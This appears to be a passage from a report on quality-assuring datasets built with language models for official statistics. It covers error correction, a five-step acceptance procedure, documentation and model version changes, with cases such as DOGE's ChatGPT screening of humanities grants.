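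The codes also allow for methods that aren't ready. In Britain, a producer can label a statistic "official statistics in development" while it tests the method with users. The label is temporary and needs the approval of the chief statistician or head of profession. The producer must explain its plans and already be confident that the figures are informative. A count more than twice the true number would not qualify, even if it were called experimental.

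The adjusted injury figures had this status from 2018 until 2024, when the regulator accredited them. In that time, the Department for Transport published them beside the unadjusted figures, refined the method and consulted users. It still publishes both, although its main figures now focus on the adjusted series, according to *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2026). A corrected count from a language model could go through the same stages, with the uncorrected count published beside it.

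For some purposes, the standards for official statistics are too lenient. Dumpert argues that it isn't critical if a model assigns one person to the wrong occupation, as long as the published statistics are accurate enough. That is reasonable for a national total, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But if a dataset puts a house on the wrong side of a conservation boundary, an opposite error elsewhere doesn't help the homeowner. Planning records and other datasets that affect individuals need a limit on errors in single records, which a code for statistics may not provide.

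### Do language models need new rules?

Choi and colleagues report that 46% of the 41 national and international organisations in a 2024 survey were using or testing AI to process data, for example to edit or classify it. Statisticians disagree about whether the existing rules are enough.

Dumpert, who works at Germany's Federal Statistical Office, considers six risks of machine learning, including incorrect statistics, leaks of sensitive data and the transfer of responsibility to an algorithm. He concludes that, for German official statistics, existing laws and quality rules deal with all of them except environmental harm. For example, German law holds the office responsible for a classification even if an algorithm made it. The argument covers machine learning used to process statistical data but leaves out generative AI that summarises, translates or drafts documents. It is less clear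 whether it covers a language model that reads news articles and turns them into a table.

The British regulator takes a similar view of its own principles of trustworthiness, quality and value. The code doesn't prescribe a particular way of producing statistics, so the principles apply to new methods as well as old ones. The regulator's paper *Think TQV* (2026) presents them as a model others can adopt.

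Choi and colleagues, from UNECE, the Bank for International Settlements and Ireland's statistical office, want new shared frameworks for generative AI. They argue that its poor traceability threatens accuracy, impartiality and trust. An abstract for the *64th ISI World Statistics Congress* makes a similar case for the UNECE framework on responsible AI, on the grounds that badly deployed models can violate privacy and reinforce biases. Yung and colleagues are in between, since their framework is meant to complement the existing ones.

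The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither proposes dropping the old principles, and the German offices have adopted binding quality rules for algorithms, though Dumpert says they don't need a separate ethical framework. They disagree more clearly about fairness. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) proposes making it a separate dimension of quality. Dumpert argues that the duty to produce accurate statistics already covers it, because an office must not systematically overcount or undercount particular groups. He may be right in principle, but an office can report good average accuracy without checking each group, and a separate fairness requirement would make that harder.

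The existing codes also leave practical questions open. The British code requires notice of planned changes in method, but an office can't give notice of a change its supplier hasn't disclosed. The code doesn't specify whether a reworded prompt counts as a new method, or how many records people should read before the office starts using a new model version. Guidance under the existing principles could settle these questions and would be easier to update than the principles as models change.

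A larger problem is that the codes don't bind most of the people who build these datasets. Dumpert's conclusion assumes that offices strictly follow German law and the quality rules, so it doesn't cover a flood archive from Google or a crash database from a university, even if a ministry uses them to decide where to spend money. The OECD argues that national statistical offices should set standards for non-official data that increasingly inform public decisions. Such standards wouldn't automatically bind a company or university, but a ministry could refuse to pay for or rely on a dataset that didn't meet them.

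## Deciding what the dataset may be used for and what to publish with it

Before accepting or refusing a dataset, an official needs to know what people will use it for. The ministry's list of 4,740 flagged crashes is good enough for some purposes and useless for others, although the model's errors are the same for all of them.

| Use | Figure that matters most | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding crashes for an engineer to read | 38% of the flagged crashes involved a cyclist, and the list contains 90% of all cyclist crashes | Accept |
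| Estimating the national share | 2.0% after correction, with a margin of 0.5 points | Accept the corrected figure only |
| Dividing money between 50 districts | A margin of about 3.6 points in each district | Refuse |
| Writing to drivers who hit a cyclist | 62% of the letters would go to the wrong people | Refuse |

An engineer using the list would read fewer than three narratives for each cyclist crash, compared with 50 if she read the whole file.

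Split evenly across 50 districts, 2,000 validation labels come to 40 each. Only 2% of crashes involve a cyclist, so each district's sample would contain 0.8 cyclist crashes on average, and about 22 of the 50 samples would contain none. The ministry could instead correct every district's count with the national error rates, but those rates may not hold everywhere. Suppose a district has 2,000 records and 40 cyclist crashes, and the model's specificity there is 0.96 rather than the national 0.97. The corrected count would be about 63 instead of 40. If the ministry divided £10 million in proportion to the corrected counts, the district would get about £310,000 instead of £200,000. The ministry couldn't detect the problem from the district's 40 labels, because they would typically include one or two false alarms at either specificity.

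The ministry can still make the list fit for this use. Having people read the flagged crashes and those most likely to have been missed, as described earlier, would leave only about 40 cyclist crashes missing nationally. Reading these 6,740 records at a minute each would take one person about three weeks, a small effort for a £10 million decision.

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) is the British government's guidance on checking analysis. It distinguishes verification, which checks that the work meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. The cyclist list could pass verification and still be the wrong basis for district budgets. *The AQuA Book* also warns that reusing old work may require repeating both checks.

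### How to reach the decision

Suppose the ministry will pay for a national cycling-safety programme if at least 1% of crashes involve a cyclist. The official can decide in five steps whether to rely on the dataset.

1. Name the decision and the error that would reverse it. The corrected estimate is 2.0%, so it would have to be at least twice the true share to reverse this one. The official and the analyst should agree on the acceptable margin before they see any results.
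2. Test whether the measured error could be that large. The interval runs from 1.5% to 2.5%, so the decision is safe from sampling error. If the threshold were 1.8%, the dataset couldn't settle the question. For a decision about one district or group, the official needs the error for that district or group.
3. Rerun the work with another model and a reworded prompt. The raw counts may differ by hundreds, but after correction with the human labels the estimates should agree within their margins. If they don't, the analyst should look for a fault in the labels, the weights or the code.
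4. Check the result against an independent source, such as hospital admissions of injured cyclists. The totals needn't match, because the sources cover different people, but the analyst should be able to explain the difference.
5. Accept, restrict or refuse the dataset in writing, for a named use and a named version. A restriction should specify which figures people may use, and a refusal should explain what evidence would change it.

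The third step is worth taking even for tasks that people find easy. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well human labellers agreed on a task and how often a model's labels led to a wrong conclusion. They advise researchers to choose models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try.

An error at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows the value of the fourth step. In June 2025, ProPublica reported on a tool that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, had built to find contracts the VA could cancel. He worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The tool sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to an older OpenAI model and asked for the contract's total value, among other things. The model returned $34 million for more than a thousand contracts, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were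 in public databases, but even without them, counting how often each value appeared would have exposed the error.

Lavingia told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected such errors, and the department said its employees reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were on the tool's list, but did not show that a wrong value had caused any cancellation. Lavingia said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The list should come with a warning like that from the start, along with the reasons for it.

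The AQuA Book also sets out who should make the decision. A commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose, an analyst does the work, an assurer checks it and an approver signs it off. One person may hold several of these roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people, so the person who wrote the ministry's prompt can't also act as the assurer. A department that commissions the work from outside remains accountable for these checks.

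The guidance sets no minimum accuracy. It recommends more checking when an error would do more harm, when the method is new, or when the decision depends heavily on one piece of analysis. If there isn't time for enough checks, this should be disclosed in the assurance statement, a short account of the checks and known limits. This approach is sensible, but the official still has to decide how much error is too much, which is why the first step matters.

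### What to publish

The next user may want the dataset for a purpose that nobody has assessed. Publishing the following items with it would let that person repeat the five steps.

| Publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A source link and quoted passage for each record | A reader can check a value without searching for the document |
| The model and its exact version | A jump in the series may coincide with a change of version |
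| The full prompt and the written rules | They define what each label means |
| The date of each run | Users can separate records processed before and after a change |
| The answer rate for each field | A percentage may rest on a small, unusual share of the records |
| The error for each field and group | A comparison is unsafe if the groups have different error rates |
| The validation data | Other analysts can recalculate the errors and correct their own estimates |
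| Known gaps in places, periods and sources | Otherwise a place with no data looks like a place with no crashes |
| Approved and refused uses, with a review date | The next user can see which uses someone has already assessed |
| A contact for corrections and a list of those made | People who find an error can report it, and people with old copies can update them |

The validation data should include the human label, the model's label and each record's chance of selection, which users need to calculate the weights. If the narratives are confidential, the ministry can publish record numbers instead of quoted passages and let approved researchers check the originals on its premises.

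When rdjarbeng checked Google's claims about Groundsource, he could confirm the number of records and found no blanks or duplicates. But he could not confirm how many articles the records came from, or how many languages those articles were in, because the file has no source links or language column.

Clear documentation also matters when the next analyst is an AI system. *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026), a study from Mathematica, tested language models on 35 statistical tasks using American survey data. Even when the models could run code on the data, their accuracy on descriptive tasks ranged from 75% to 92%. Poorly labelled variables and weak documentation made the results worse, though the study's summary doesn't give the size of this effect. A model, or a hurried person, could easily count the entries in a column called "cyclist" without checking where they came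 from. The name "cyclist_model_flag_unreviewed" is clumsy but much harder to misread, because it shows that a model produced the entries and nobody has reviewed them.

### When the model changes

An approval covers one version of the model, so the ministry has to reconsider the approval when the supplier updates or retires that version. The ministry should keep every old label with its narrative. It can then run the new version on the same narratives and compare the results, even if the old model is no longer available. In the earlier example, the old version produced 4,740 flags from one year's records, and the new version produced 2,780 from the same records.

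The new version also needs its own error rates. People can reuse the old validation sample, but they should add a random selection of the records where the versions disagree and read those too. If the new version has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects its 2.78% to 2.0%, the same share as before.

Multiplying all the earlier counts by 2,780 / 4,740, or 0.59, instead of doing this work gives the right result only for years with the same share of cyclist crashes as the overlap year. Suppose an earlier year had 4,000 cyclist crashes, twice as many as last year, among 100,000 records. The old version would have flagged 6,480 records.

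| Method | Earlier year | Last year | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the old count by 0.59 | 3,800 | 2,780 | 27% |
| Run the new version on both years | 4,560 | 2,780 | 39% |
| Correct each year for its version's errors | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

Only the correction recovers the true fall. If the old narratives no longer exist, the ministry can still correct each year's count using the error rates of the version that produced it, but only if it measured those rates at the time.

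The ministry should then publish the revised series beside the old one, with a list of the changes. ACLED, a project that records political violence, publishes such notices. Its *Data Update* (2025), from September, lists 50 new events, 11 corrections and 328 additional deaths in Nigeria over less than three months. In March 2026, ACLED added at least 1,400 more Nigerian events from March to September 2025, a period in which it had lost some of its sources. Anyone still using an earlier copy would undercount the violence in those months. A version number and date on every chart would help readers spot when it uses an old copy.

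A review date is also useful when nothing seems to have changed. The Government Analysis Function suggests setting a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis or model, and reporting regularly to the commissioner on whether the model still works as expected. The ministry could withdraw its approval if a regular check finds an error above the agreed margin.

### How warnings get lost

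Even a well-documented dataset can mislead people who see only a copy. In May 2014, after more than 200 schoolgirls were kidnapped in Chibok, Nigeria, the news site FiveThirtyEight published a chart and map of kidnappings in the country. The data came from GDELT, a database that software builds from news reports. According to Source's *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data*, FiveThirtyEight's articles reported 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of the year. GDELT listed 151 for the day of the Chibok attack alone, because it counted reports of the same event separately.

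The map also showed a cluster in central Nigeria because GDELT placed reports that gave no location at the centre of the country. The map did not distinguish these points from the others. FiveThirtyEight admitted all this in a correction that Salon (2014) reprinted, and said it should have written "media reports of kidnappings". The GDELT Project's *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* had called the first chart "great", so a dataset still needs an independent check even when its producer praises the analysis.

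Language models have made such datasets easier to build, but copies can still lose the same information. Rdjarbeng published a version of Groundsource that replaces each outline with a single point at its centre, so a flood somewhere in a large district appears on a map as a dot in the middle. The file still lists the area of each original outline, so users can exclude the largest, but the map in his tutorial includes them. *Quality assuring analysis*, guidance for British government analysts, applies the AQuA Book's checks to visualisations and spreadsheets too. A dashboard therefore needs its own check, even if its data have passed one.

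Warnings can disappear from a briefing just as easily. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a ruling by a federal court in New York, describes how DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities in April 2025. The endowment's staff had rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related topics. Justin Fox of DOGE gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions for grants that the staff had marked "not applicable" and asked, without defining DEI, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

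That question might have produced a reasonable list of grants for someone to review, since a broad question misses little. But a "yes" was very weak evidence for ending a grant. ChatGPT flagged a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps because it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fortune (2026) found that ChatGPT had flagged two of the 11 grants in the spreadsheet that involved new heating and cooling equipment. Differences in the grants' descriptions may explain some of this inconsistency, but it should have prompted a closer look.

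Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in one list, which had a "yes" or "no" and a short rationale for each grant. Nobody told Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. When lawyers later showed him some of ChatGPT's rationales, he agreed that they didn't make sense. If the list had included a column giving the origin of each label, he could have seen which ones came from ChatGPT. The government's first set of documents for the court didn't mention ChatGPT, and the details emerged only after the judge ordered the government to produce more.

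The warning might not have saved the grants, since DOGE refused when McDonald asked it to spare projects whose rationale showed no connection to DEI. The court ruled the terminations unlawful because they violated the Constitution and DOGE had no authority to make them, not because of ChatGPT's error rate. An appeals court is now considering the case, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

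Warnings are hardest to preserve when a dataset becomes training data. Suppose another team trains a small model on the ministry's 4,740 flags as if they were all correct. If the model copies them perfectly, it will score 100% when the team tests it against more of the ministry's flags, but its precision will still be 38%. Its output won't show where the error came from. The ministry can reduce this risk by publishing the human-labelled sample as a separate test set and asking anyone who trains on the flags to report results against it. The team would then discover the false alarms before giving its model to someone else.
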